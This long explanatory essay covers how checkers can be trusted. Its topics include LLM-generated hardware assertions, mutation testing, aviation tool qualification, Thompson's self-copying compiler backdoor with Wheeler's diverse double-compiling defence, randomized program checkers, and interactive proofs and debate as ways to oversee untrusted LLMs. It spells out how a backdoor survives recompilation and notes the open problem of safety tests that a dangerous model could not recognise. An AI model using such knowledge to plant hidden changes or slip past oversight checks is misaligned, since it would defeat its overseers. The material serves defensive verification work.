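To test whether a snapshot would catch real damage, they inserted a timing bug into one module by hand, and an assertion failed as it should. They also asked a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to reorganise another module without changing its behaviour. The agent attached an output to the wrong state, and an assertion from the original version caught the mistake. These are good demonstrations, but two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

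SVApshot does not check whether the original circuit was right, as Homs and colleagues state. Given the faulty counter, it could even erase evidence of the bug. Suppose the LLM wrote a correct assertion that a counter at 9 goes to 0 next. The formal tool would refute it, SVApshot would prompt the LLM to repair the assertion, and the LLM would probably change the 9 to a 10. The proof would then succeed, and the snapshot would protect the bug against later fixes. An engineer could guard against this by reading the failed assertions before the repairs begin.

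When the counter is correct, the snapshot is a good independent reference for checking later changes. If an LLM changed the 9 to a 10 during a reorganisation, the old assertion would fail, regardless of how the LLM interpreted the specification.

### What injected bugs measure

Inserting a bug on purpose tests the checker instead of the circuit. Mutation testing does this systematically. A program makes many small changes to a design, each producing a *mutant*, and counts how many mutants the checks reject. Zheng and colleagues consider rejected mutants stronger evidence than a successful proof, since they show that the checks can fail when something is wrong. They add that the count depends on how closely the inserted faults resemble real ones.

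It also depends on the design that the program starts from. Suppose the program starts from the faulty counter and creates four mutants that wrap after 9, 10, 12 and 13 values. The faulty testbench checks for 11, so it rejects all four, including the correct counter, and gets a perfect score.

A test like this helps estimate *m*, the ordinary misses, but not *c*. The program could detect the misreading only if it started from a counter that someone had confirmed independently. The testbench would then fail the correct design and pass the mutant that wraps after 11. AutoEval, the evaluation method that came with AutoBench, takes a similar approach, running each testbench on both a correct design and mutants.

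### Independent tests that check very little

A testbench can be free of the model's errors and still be nearly useless. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) built the *NotSoTiny* benchmark from designs submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a programme that lets many people share the cost of making a chip. They removed one module at a time from a design and asked LLMs to write the missing module from the surrounding code. The projects came with their own tests, which the LLMs being evaluated did not help write.

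Of the generated code that compiled, 95–97% passed those tests. Ghorab and colleagues found that the median testbench covered about 67% of its design and contained a single assertion, a line that compares a result with an expected value. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and coverage of at least 80%. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that counting assertions is a coarse measure, because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of values. But the faulty counter would pass a test that ran it for a hundred ticks, with full coverage, if the only assertion was that it started at 0.

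Ghorab and colleagues replaced the tests with formal equivalence checking. A tool feeds the same inputs to the generated module and the original, and searches for any case where their outputs differ. For circuits with memory, the search covers 30 clock cycles, so it may miss differences that appear later. With this check, the best models scored only about 20–23%.

Qwen3-Coder, the highest scorer, wrote code that compiled in 86.8% of tasks and matched the original in 23.4%. If the original tests passed 95% of its compiling code, they would pass about 82 answers in every 100, and the equivalence check would accept about 23 of those. Some of the other 59 may be harmless, because the models had no specification to follow and a module can differ from the original without affecting the rest of the chip. Still, the gap is far too large to treat a pass from the original tests as strong evidence.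 Here *c* may well be close to zero, but *m* is very high.

### How far aviation trusts its tools

Civil aviation, a safety-critical industry, has detailed rules that mostly hold test tools to a lower standard than the products they check. This suggests that a checker doesn't have to be more trustworthy than its target.

RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. It grades software by the worst result of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) through level D (minor) to level E (no effect on safety). If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output in the prescribed way, the team must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for its job. Three criteria sort tools by the harm they could do. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what a team must show at each of five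 tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
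| Criterion 3: only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 requires a tool's makers to develop it with much the same rigour as level A software. An ordinary test tool needs only TQL-5, the lowest level, even when it tests the most critical software on an aircraft. At that level, the team states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it, but doesn't have to know how the tool was built.

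The reason is that a test tool's failure does harm only when the code already contains a mistake. If a code generator puts a mistake into 10 of every 1,000 modules and nobody verifies its output, all 10 fly with a mistake. If programmers make mistakes at the same rate and a test tool misses a tenth of them, only one module in 1,000 flies with a mistake, even though the test tool fails at its job ten times as often as the generator does.

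Criterion 2 covers a tool whose results replace other safeguards. A program that proves the absence of division by zero falls under criterion 3 if the team still runs all its other tests, but under criterion 2 if the team uses the proof to justify skipping some of them. If the skipped tests would have caught nine in ten of the errors that the program missed, dropping them makes an undetected error ten times as likely. For software at levels A and B, the move to criterion 2 raises the required qualification from TQL-5 to TQL-4.

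This arithmetic assumes that the tool's failures are unrelated to the programmers' mistakes. If the test tool shared three quarters of those mistakes and missed a tenth of the rest, nearly eight modules in 1,000 would fly with a mistake instead of one. DO-178C addresses the human version of this problem by requiring independence for many checks on the most critical software, meaning that someone other than the developer, or a tool that does an equivalent job, must do the checking. The rules call for separation between the checker and its target, and are stricter about the tool itself when fewer other checks could catch its errors. They therefore don't support the claim that a checker must always be more trustworthy than its target.

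An LLM that wrote both the software and its tests would not fit well in the bottom row of the table, because it could insert an error and then miss the same error. If a tool has several functions, DO-330 applies the strictest relevant level to the whole tool unless the team can show that the functions are adequately protected from one another. Starting a new conversation with the same LLM would hardly show that, because the LLM's training is the same in both conversations.

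DO-254 is the corresponding standard for electronic hardware such as the counter. An early step in its tool assessment procedure is to determine whether anyone independently assesses the tool's output. If so, the tool itself needs no further assessment. To assess a verification tool's output independently, a person can review it, or the team can compare it with the output of a separate tool that does the same job.

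This option matters for LLMs because it is hard to see how a model whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers could meet the strictest tool requirements. Under DO-254, a team could let an LLM of unknown reliability write the counter if something else checked the result thoroughly. That check could include the engineer's one-line reference, but not the LLM's own testbench, because the testbench expects the counter to wrap after 11.

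## A compiler that compiles itself

The simulators and formal tools in the last two cases are also programs, produced with a compiler. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into an executable, the string of ones and zeros that a processor runs. People read source code but hardly ever read executables, so a program's users depend on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

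Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. In 1984, for instance, the Unix compiler for C was written in C. Another compiler has to translate the first version, but after that each version can translate the source of the next. If a new version produces faster programs, its developers can compile it with itself to get a faster compiler. But a fault in one executable can also end up in the next.

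### A fact that is no longer in the source

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained how this can happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. C programmers write certain unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter, and he wanted to add `\v` for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The tidy way to write this in the compiler's source is "if you see `\v`, return `\v`", but the existing compiler rejects that line because it has no code for `\v` yet. So the programmer writes 11 instead, compiles the source once, installs the result, and then changes the 11 back to `\v`. The new compiler translates `\v` correctly, including in its own source. The number 11 is now only in the executable, and the compiler puts it into each new executable it compiles from that source.

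A hidden fault can spread in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new executable. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it with the tampered executable would contain both changes.

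Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Inspecting the source code cannot reveal a fault that is only in the executable. He added that he could have put the fault in any other program that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

Recompiling from clean source doesn't help either, because the tampered compiler does the recompiling. Ordinary tests would probably miss the change, since the login program behaves normally until someone types the secret password. Many developers run a "bootstrap test", in which a compiler translates its own source and the resulting compiler translates that source again. The two outputs should be identical. A well-made tampered compiler passes this test because it inserts the same change each time. The overlap in errors, *c*, is 1 for this fault, as it was for Roxanne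 and her fuel gauge.

Thompson's own tampered compiler was not quite so well made. He tried it on another group at Bell Labs, and they noticed something odd, though for years the accepted story was that they hadn't. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, on the computer security researcher's website, corrects that story. Thompson explained in 2021 that a bug had made the compiler one byte longer at every recompilation. The group saw the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, though Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found. A self-check did expose a fault here, much as measuring in two parts exposed the fault in the carpenter's tape, but only because the bug had created an inconsistency to notice.

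### Compiling the source twice

"Everyone knows that there's no defense", wrote Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, before introducing a paper that offered one. This was Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), which developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) needs the suspect compiler's executable, the source that supposedly produced it, and a second compiler from somewhere else. It has three steps:

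1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare this new executable with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The result of step 1 will look nothing like the suspect executable, because different compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave the same. If two C compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, they produce different executables that both print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another executable. The suspect compiler and the result of step 1 are supposed to be translations of the same source, so they should produce identical output from identical input.

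In step 2 that input is the compiler's own source. The suspect compiler's makers say they produced it by compiling this source with a compiler built from the same source, so step 2 should reproduce it exactly. If the suspect executable contains something the source doesn't account for, the comparison will fail. The suspect compiler never runs in these three steps, so it can't interfere with them.

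Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extends the method to compilers that a different "parent" compiler produced, such as an older version of the same compiler. In that case, step 1 uses the parent's source.

The outcome depends on both compilers:

| Suspect compiler | What the second compiler does to this source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
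| Clean | Translates it faithfully | Match |
| Clean | Mistranslates it so that the output changes | Mismatch, a false alarm |
| Tampered | Translates it faithfully | Mismatch |
| Tampered | Inserts a different hidden change | Mismatch |
| Tampered | Inserts exactly the same hidden change | Match, a false pass |

An attacker can get the false pass in the last row only by tampering with the second compiler in exactly the same way. The defender can choose that compiler after the attack, repeat the process with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

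### What the comparison assumes

The compiler must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Even a compilation time written into the file will cause a mismatch. The source, settings and libraries must be the ones the makers used. The second compiler must be able to translate that source and give every construct in it the meaning that the suspect compiler's makers intended. Both the second compiler and the computer that runs the process must be free of the same hidden change.

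Wheeler's dissertation includes a formal proof that diverse double-compiling (DDC) works when its assumptions hold. An automated prover produced the proof, and Wheeler used a separate tool to check it. It takes evidence to judge whether the assumptions hold in a particular case, so Wheeler compares passing the DDC test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

Somebody could have tampered with the second compiler too. Checking it with DDC would take a third compiler, and so on, until the defender either accepts some compiler on other grounds or reasons in a circle. This is the problem of the criterion again. Wheeler's dissertation recommends diversity. An old compiler with a separate history is a good choice, provided that the copy really is old, because an attacker could hardly have planted a change aimed at a compiler that did not yet exist. Running the process on a different processor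 and operating system also helps. The defender still has to trust something, but assuming that several unrelated executables do not contain the same sabotage is a much weaker assumption than trusting a single one.

### Three demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, using the GNU project's much larger GCC as the second compiler. tcc reproduced itself perfectly, but DDC gave a mismatch. One cause was a bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers. When tcc compiled its own source, the resulting compiler sometimes produced a six-byte form of an instruction where a GCC-built copy produced a three-byte form. The two forms had the same effect, so the bug caused no visible errors. The other cause was two unused bytes that tcc never set to a fixed value. After Wheeler patched both problems, the files matched.

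The instruction bug is a real example of a shared error. Each copy of tcc passed it to the next, so comparing tcc with itself could not reveal it. GCC handled the same conversion correctly. The demonstration was weaker evidence about sabotage, because GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain. If that GCC had planted a hidden change in tcc, the change could have appeared on both sides of the comparison.

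Wheeler's dissertation also describes a test of DDC on a compiler known to be corrupted. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both translated an ordinary sample program correctly, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. DDC's result matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one, and the differences exposed code that checked for a login program. The corrupted compiler reproduced itself perfectly, which supports the claim that a system cannot certify itself.

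For the third demonstration, Wheeler used an Intel compiler to check the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4. This check also failed at first, because GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. A different compiler had therefore produced part of the finished program. After he corrected this, the results were identical. He had built that copy of GCC for the experiment after attempts to reproduce the one in Fedora Linux failed because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was made. The check did not cover the assembler and linker, separate programs that finish the translation.

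These demonstrations show that DDC is practical for a large compiler and can catch a planted fault. They include only one corrupted compiler, a small one, so the main grounds for expecting DDC to catch others are the proof and its assumptions.

### A worse compiler can be a good checker

The second compiler can be slow, produce slow programs and lack most features people want. It needs to translate only one program correctly, the source of the compiler being checked. A compiler that failed on nine programs out of ten could still expose a tampered GCC if it compiled GCC's source correctly. It could even contain hidden changes of its own, so long as they did not affect how it compiled that source.

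DDC is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a checker must be more trustworthy than its target. Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted" only in the sense that the defender has good reason to believe it won't distort this particular comparison. To defeat DDC, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers. Replacing the suspect compiler with the second one for all work would lose this advantage, because everything would again depend on a single executable.

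Evidence suggests that separately written programs are less independent than they look. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some parts of a specification are hard for everyone. Wheeler accepts this result in his dissertation and concedes that two compilers could mistranslate the same source in the same way by accident. But DDC is meant to detect a change that recognises particular programs and copies itself, which two groups of programmers are very unlikely to write by mistake. Also, only one input matters in DDC, the compiler's source, whereas Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on all of theirs.

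### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, so if the source contains a secret password, the executable will too. Someone still has to read the source, and it may mislead them. In 2003 an attacker tried to slip two lines into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with `=` where a reader would expect `==`. The lines looked like a routine test that compares two values, but the `=` would have changed one of them.

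A compiler's executable can also be compromised when its current source is clean. An attacker could put a self-copying change into the source of version 2 and remove it from version 3. If developers compile version 3 with version 2, the change survives in the executable, and a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 won't find it. Wheeler's dissertation recommends running DDC on every release before anyone compiles with it.

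A match therefore makes a compiler's source worth reading, but it doesn't make the compiler safe. This answers much of Thompson's argument, since people can check code they didn't write, though they still have to trust something while they do it.

### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

DDC needs reproducible builds, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bits. Many software projects now work towards these for their own sake. Independent groups can compile a program and compare their results with the published executable, which would expose tampering with the publisher's build computer. According to Wheeler, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, aims to make all its packages reproducible, and the Yocto project, which produces Linux systems for devices, tests every build automatically. Adoption elsewhere is less certain. Simon Butler and colleagues interviewed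 software companies in 2022 and found that engineers valued reproducible builds, but the companies saw no tangible business value in them.

Reproducibility alone does not defeat Thompson's attack, because everyone may be using the same tampered compiler. Bootstrappable builds address this by reducing the set of ready-made executables they start from, ideally to something small enough for a person to inspect. GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter, does this for the Guix operating system, and one release helped halve the size of the executables that Guix users have to trust.

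Mes is also the one real-world application of DDC that Wheeler describes on his page. Its developers compiled it on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC and got the same bits each time. They later repeated this with tcc. Wheeler welcomes the result but points out that the GCC versions are closely related and the systems around them had much in common, so the added confidence is limited. The newest related work on his page, Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), starts the chain from the standard Unix command interpreter.

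### Why two language models cannot be compared this way

DDC works because the source determines exactly what the compiler should output, but no source determines an LLM's answers in that way. Its developers write a training program, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that this program adjusts to fit a huge amount of text, usually from a random starting point. Two companies that train models separately will end up with different numbers, and neither set is the correct one, so a bit-for-bit comparison would always fail, even if neither model had a fault. Step 2 has no equivalent either, because an LLM that is given its own training program to read does not produce a copy of itself.

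A developer who had recorded the training text, the program and every random choice might be able to repeat a training run exactly. That would be a reproducible build, and it could show that nobody had altered the model's weights after training. But if the original model had learned something false from the text, the repeated run would produce a model with the same error.

The remaining option is to compare how two models behave, which is much harder. Wheeler notes in his dissertation that no general procedure can decide whether even two ordinary executables always behave alike. People can compare two LLMs' answers to a sample of questions, but they will later ask questions outside that sample, and two differently worded answers may both be right. Knight and Leveson's finding matters far more here than it did for DDC, because the errors people want to catch are mostly accidental and the possible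 inputs are unlimited.

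## A program questioned about its own answers

Nobody can compare two programs on every possible input, but a user usually needs only one answer at a time and can often check it quickly. The lecture slides *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* include an example from Mathematica 4.2, a mathematics package. Given the task of finding the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, it returned 2, although no such x exists. Substituting 2 into the first condition reveals the mistake, but running Mathematica again would not, because the same code would return the same wrong answer.

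Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a theory on this kind of test in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Take a program P that is supposed to solve some problem, such as multiplying matrices. A checker receives P, one input and a whole number k that sets how sure the user wants to be, and it may run P on other inputs as well. Blum's definition, which Kompella and Adleman (1991) reprint in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, makes two demands:

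- If P is correct on every input, the checker must output CORRECT with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P's answer to this input is wrong, the checker must output BUGGY with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may output either BUGGY or CORRECT. BUGGY therefore means that P has a fault somewhere, while CORRECT applies only to P's answer on this input. The definition covers every P that always halts, and its probabilities come only from the checker's random choices, so the bound on false passes doesn't depend on which bugs are common.

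Every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares its answer with P's. But anyone who had that program would not need P in the first place. Kompella and Adleman therefore call a checker fast only if its own running time, not counting the time P spends on queries, becomes a vanishing fraction of the time the problem requires as the inputs grow. A checker that fast cannot be solving the problem again.

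### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB of two matrices, we multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add up the results. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C without computing AB. Lecture notes from the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* date the method to 1977 and describe it as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms.

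The checker picks a random vector r, a column of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is AB, the two results are always equal.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The last entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8, or 18 + 32. A program that forgets to carry the one in that sum returns 40 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

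| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 40) | Mismatch |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 83) | Mismatch |

Two of the four vectors miss the error because they multiply the faulty column by zero. No wrong product can pass the check with more than half of the vectors. UC Riverside's *FreivaldsTrick*, a page of class notes, proves the key step by pairing each vector with the one that differs from it only in position j, where column j of C has a wrong entry. Switching from one vector to its partner changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts in the row with the wrong entry, so at least one vector in each pair exposes the error.

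After 20 rounds with fresh vectors, a wrong product passes every check with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. In the arithmetic at the start of this reference, repeated checks stopped helping because the checker missed some errors every time. Here at least half the vectors expose any error, whatever caused it, so *c*, the overlap in errors, is zero.

The checking also takes little computation. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A round of Freivalds' test takes three products of a matrix and a vector, as Raskhodnikova (2022) explains in *Randomness in Computing*, or at most three million multiplications. Twenty rounds therefore take at most 6% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method, and the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

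The guarantee holds only if the program returns C before the checker picks r. If the program had advance access to r = (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. The checker's arithmetic also has to be correct. With the vector (0, 1), the checker has to add 18 and 32 again, and if it used the program's faulty addition, it would get 40 again and miss the error.

### Two graphs and a hidden coin

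Unlike Freivalds' test, which never runs the program a second time, Blum and Kannan's best-known checker runs it many times and uses its answers to new questions to help test its original answer.

The problem is graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic, or match, if we can pair off their dots so that the lines coincide. For example, the chains 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 match because both are four dots in a row. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair off the dots of two 20-dot graphs. Practical programs handle most graphs quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast, meaning to run in polynomial time, on all of them. Testing a proposed pairing takes only 190 comparisons, one for each pair of dots in the first graph.

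The encyclopedia article *GI (complexity)* outlines the checker, which first runs P on the two graphs, G and H. Its next step depends on P's answer.

If P answers that they match, the checker uses P to find the pairing. It marks one dot in G and one in H by attaching the same distinctive cluster of extra dots to each, then runs P on the marked graphs. If P answers that these don't match, the checker moves the mark in H to another dot and tries again. Once P accepts a pair, the checker keeps those marks and moves on to the next dot in G with a new kind of mark. For 20 dots this takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 queries. If P rejects every dot in H, it has contradicted its earlier answer, and the checker outputs BUGGY. Otherwise the checker has a complete pairing and compares the lines directly.

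If P answers that G and H differ, there is no pairing to inspect, so the checker secretly flips a coin to choose G or H, renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random, and runs P on the result and G. If G and H really differ, the renumbered graph matches G only when the coin chose G, so a correct program's answer always reveals which graph was chosen.

Now suppose P has wrongly answered that the chains 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3 differ. There are 12 ways to number a chain of four dots, and random renumbering makes each equally likely whichever chain the coin selected. A result such as 3–1–4–2 therefore gives no clue about which chain it came from. However P works, it has exactly a 50% chance of matching the coin in each round, and its chance of getting through 20 rounds is again less than one in a million.

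### Where the outside evidence comes in

P does nearly all the difficult computation here, but the checker never has to trust its answers. When P answers "match", the checker uses P's later answers only to find a possible pairing, then compares the lines directly. This comparison doesn't depend on P, so no fault in P can make a wrong pairing fit.

When P answers "differ", the independent referent is the checker's coin flip. The coin has nothing to do with graphs, but P can learn how it landed only through a difference between G and H. If P keeps identifying the result, the difference must exist. The result has to stay secret, because a program that could read the checker's memory or predict its random numbers would pass every round.

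Kompella and Adleman's own checker shows why consistent answers would not be enough. It checks modular exponentiation, which means finding the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m, a calculation RSA encryption relies on. The checker uses the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. For example, dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, but suppose P returns 4. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and P correctly returns 2 for 3² and 3 for 3⁷. By the rule, 4 × 2 should leave the same remainder as 3⁷, but it leaves 1 instead of 3, so P's answers contradict each other.

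A program that always returned 1 would never produce such a contradiction, because 1 × 1 = 1. Its answers would agree with each other, like measurements from the carpenter's evenly stretched tape. Kompella and Adleman's checker catches this program by working out the smallest cases itself. For example, P must return 3 for 3¹. The checker then uses P's answers for short exponents to test its answers for longer ones, doubling the length each time. Reaching an exponent of 1,024 binary digits takes ten doublings, whereas the fastest known method of calculating the power needs a number of multiplications that grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits.

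The same algebra can correct wrong answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that, for certain problems, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on any input. To find 3⁵, we can run P on 3⁵⁺ᶠ and 3ᶠ for a random f and divide. If P fails on 1% of exponents, both answers will be right about 98% of the time, and a majority vote over several choices of f makes an error very unlikely. The vote works even if P always fails on the exponent 5, because the random choices spread the queries over other exponents. In the earlier vote among circuit designs, a misreading of the specification could affect most of the designs, because they all came from the same one.

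### Who checks the checker

A program with one of these checkers built in verifies its own answers. That refutes the claim that no system can verify itself, at least for single answers to certain mathematical questions. But the main program cannot certify anything on its own. The system must also include random numbers that the main program cannot predict and a few lines of code that somebody has good reason to trust.

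*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes programs that return a certificate with each answer. A validator only a few lines long, which is much easier to trust than the main program, uses the certificate to check the answer. The article gives sorting as an example. For the input 30, 10, 20, the program returns 10, 20, 30 and the certificate 2, 3, 1, which lists each number's original position. The validator checks that the output is in order, that each number came from the stated position, and that no position appears twice. The last check catches a program that returns 10, 10, 30 with the certificate 2, 2, 1.

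One validator works for every sorting program that supplies such a certificate, and the article's version comes with a formal proof of correctness. Proving the main program correct can take far more work. The article cites a 1,000-line compiler optimisation whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time.

The validator has to be more reliable at checking than the program is at sorting, but it doesn't have to be able to sort. Likewise, the graph checker cannot solve graph isomorphism without P. A weak checker can therefore certify the answers of a much more capable program.

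Hardware can use the same approach. After Intel's Pentium processor turned out to make division errors, *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building checkers into hardware and software to catch such errors as they happen. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor is an obvious check on division, as long as the multiplication circuit doesn't have a matching fault.

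This certifies one answer at a time, so the checker has to run again for the next. It also needs an exact statement of what a right answer is, and even that may not be enough. For example, a program might be asked whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If the answer is yes, those values are a certificate that is easy to check, but if it is no, the certificate is a formal proof, which may be enormously long. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* lists as an open question whether every specification can have certificates.

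### Interactive proofs and language models

The hidden coin is an example of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* of a claim by answering its questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with a small probability. Mori and Itoh describe program checking as an application of this idea in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it takes an impractically long time.

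Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum laid some of the groundwork for using an LLM as the prover with "self-proving models", trained models (not necessarily LLMs) that answer a question and then prove the answer correct to a fixed, human-written verifier. The guarantee against false claims is as strong as in the classical theory, because it comes from the verifier and holds for any model. Training affects only how often the model proves its true answers. But the method covers only questions that already have interactive proofs, and most questions people ask LLMs don't have them.

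Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, try to extend the theory to tasks that depend on human judgement. Their example is a long legal contract, where an expert can judge any passage but has no time to read them all. They treat the expert as an "oracle", a source that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. Earlier theorists had used *debate* for such tasks, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, so they look for proofs that work with a single model.

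Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method of this kind can work for every task. If a result depends on 1,000 expert judgements and any wrong one could change it, the verifier has to check all 1,000.

Chen and colleagues have two ways round this. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula into which any database can be converted, its algebraic structure means the verifier needs only a single query. For human judgement, they instead assume that the task is "robust", meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. Suppose that fraction is 5%. To change the result, a model would have to misreport more than 5% of the judgements, and 100 random spot checks would miss all of these less than 0.6% of the time, whether there were 1,000 judgements or a million. The actual protocols for robust tasks are more complicated, because one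 judgement may determine what the model should ask the expert next. The model therefore has to send a checksum, a short summary of its questions and answers, before the verifier reveals which ones it will inspect. Freivalds' test similarly requires the program to return C before the checker picks a vector.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes and a sensible procedure should tolerate a few. That seems right for an overall quality score, but much less so for safety, since one hidden clause can ruin a contract and one line can put a secret password into a login program. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority view, which removes occasional mistakes but not one that most of them share. Their results are theorems, not experiments with LLMs.

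Human verifiers also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, and studies people who don't. Suppose a person running Freivalds' test overlooks one mismatch in ten. A wrong product then survives each round with a probability of up to 0.55 instead of 0.5, so its chance of surviving 20 rounds is still at most about 1 in 150,000. But this assumes that the lapses are independent. Someone who never looks at the last entry would miss the error in the two-by-two example in every round.

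Using a second LLM as the verifier gives up the formal guarantees of interactive proofs, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) acknowledges. The paper has one off-the-shelf LLM question another about its answers to expert questions, and examines whether the verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from ones that a system should withhold. Testing this requires answers already known to be right or wrong, so the method needs a separate source of truth before anyone can rely on it.

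Many practical questions have no exact test. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives the example of whether an outside parser, a program that reads and interprets data, is safe to use. Whether an AI model is safe is another such question. The graph checker can disguise its question because renumbering the dots provably leaves the right answer unchanged. Nobody knows how to disguise a safety test so that a dangerous model could do no better than guess. And when a model behaves well in the test, the checker has nothing like a pairing of dots to inspect.

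## Proof checkers and the errors AI found in them

A formal proof is also a certificate, and it can settle far more questions than a pairing of dots can. Finding one may take years, but once somebody has written out every step in a formal language, a fairly simple program can check it. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) help people write these steps and check them. The proofs can come from an LLM that often makes mistakes, because only the *kernel*, a small part of the proof assistant, determines whether a proof is valid.

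Lean's kernel works by checking types. Programming languages sort values into types to prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a date. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. If an LLM writes a function that doesn't swap the two, the function returns a value of type "A and B" where the statement requires "B and A", and the kernel rejects it.

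In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code into Lean and had AI systems prove it correct. They argue that it doesn't matter how the AI found a proof because the kernel checks every one, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". Soundness means never accepting a false statement, so their conclusion holds only if the kernel itself is sound.

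A single soundness bug in a kernel can be enough to let someone prove any statement, true or false. Suppose a kernel accepted both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". From the first, it follows that "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". Since it is not raining, the moon must be made of cheese. Lean and Rocq have a statement called `False` that nobody should be able to prove, and every other statement follows from it. People therefore demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of `False`.

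### What Gödel's theorem rules out

The claim that no system can verify itself often rests on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Such a theory can express, as a statement about numbers, that it is consistent, meaning that none of its proofs ends in a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove this statement.

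A theory's proof of its own consistency could not reassure anyone who doubted the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem implies that such a proof would show the theory is inconsistent.

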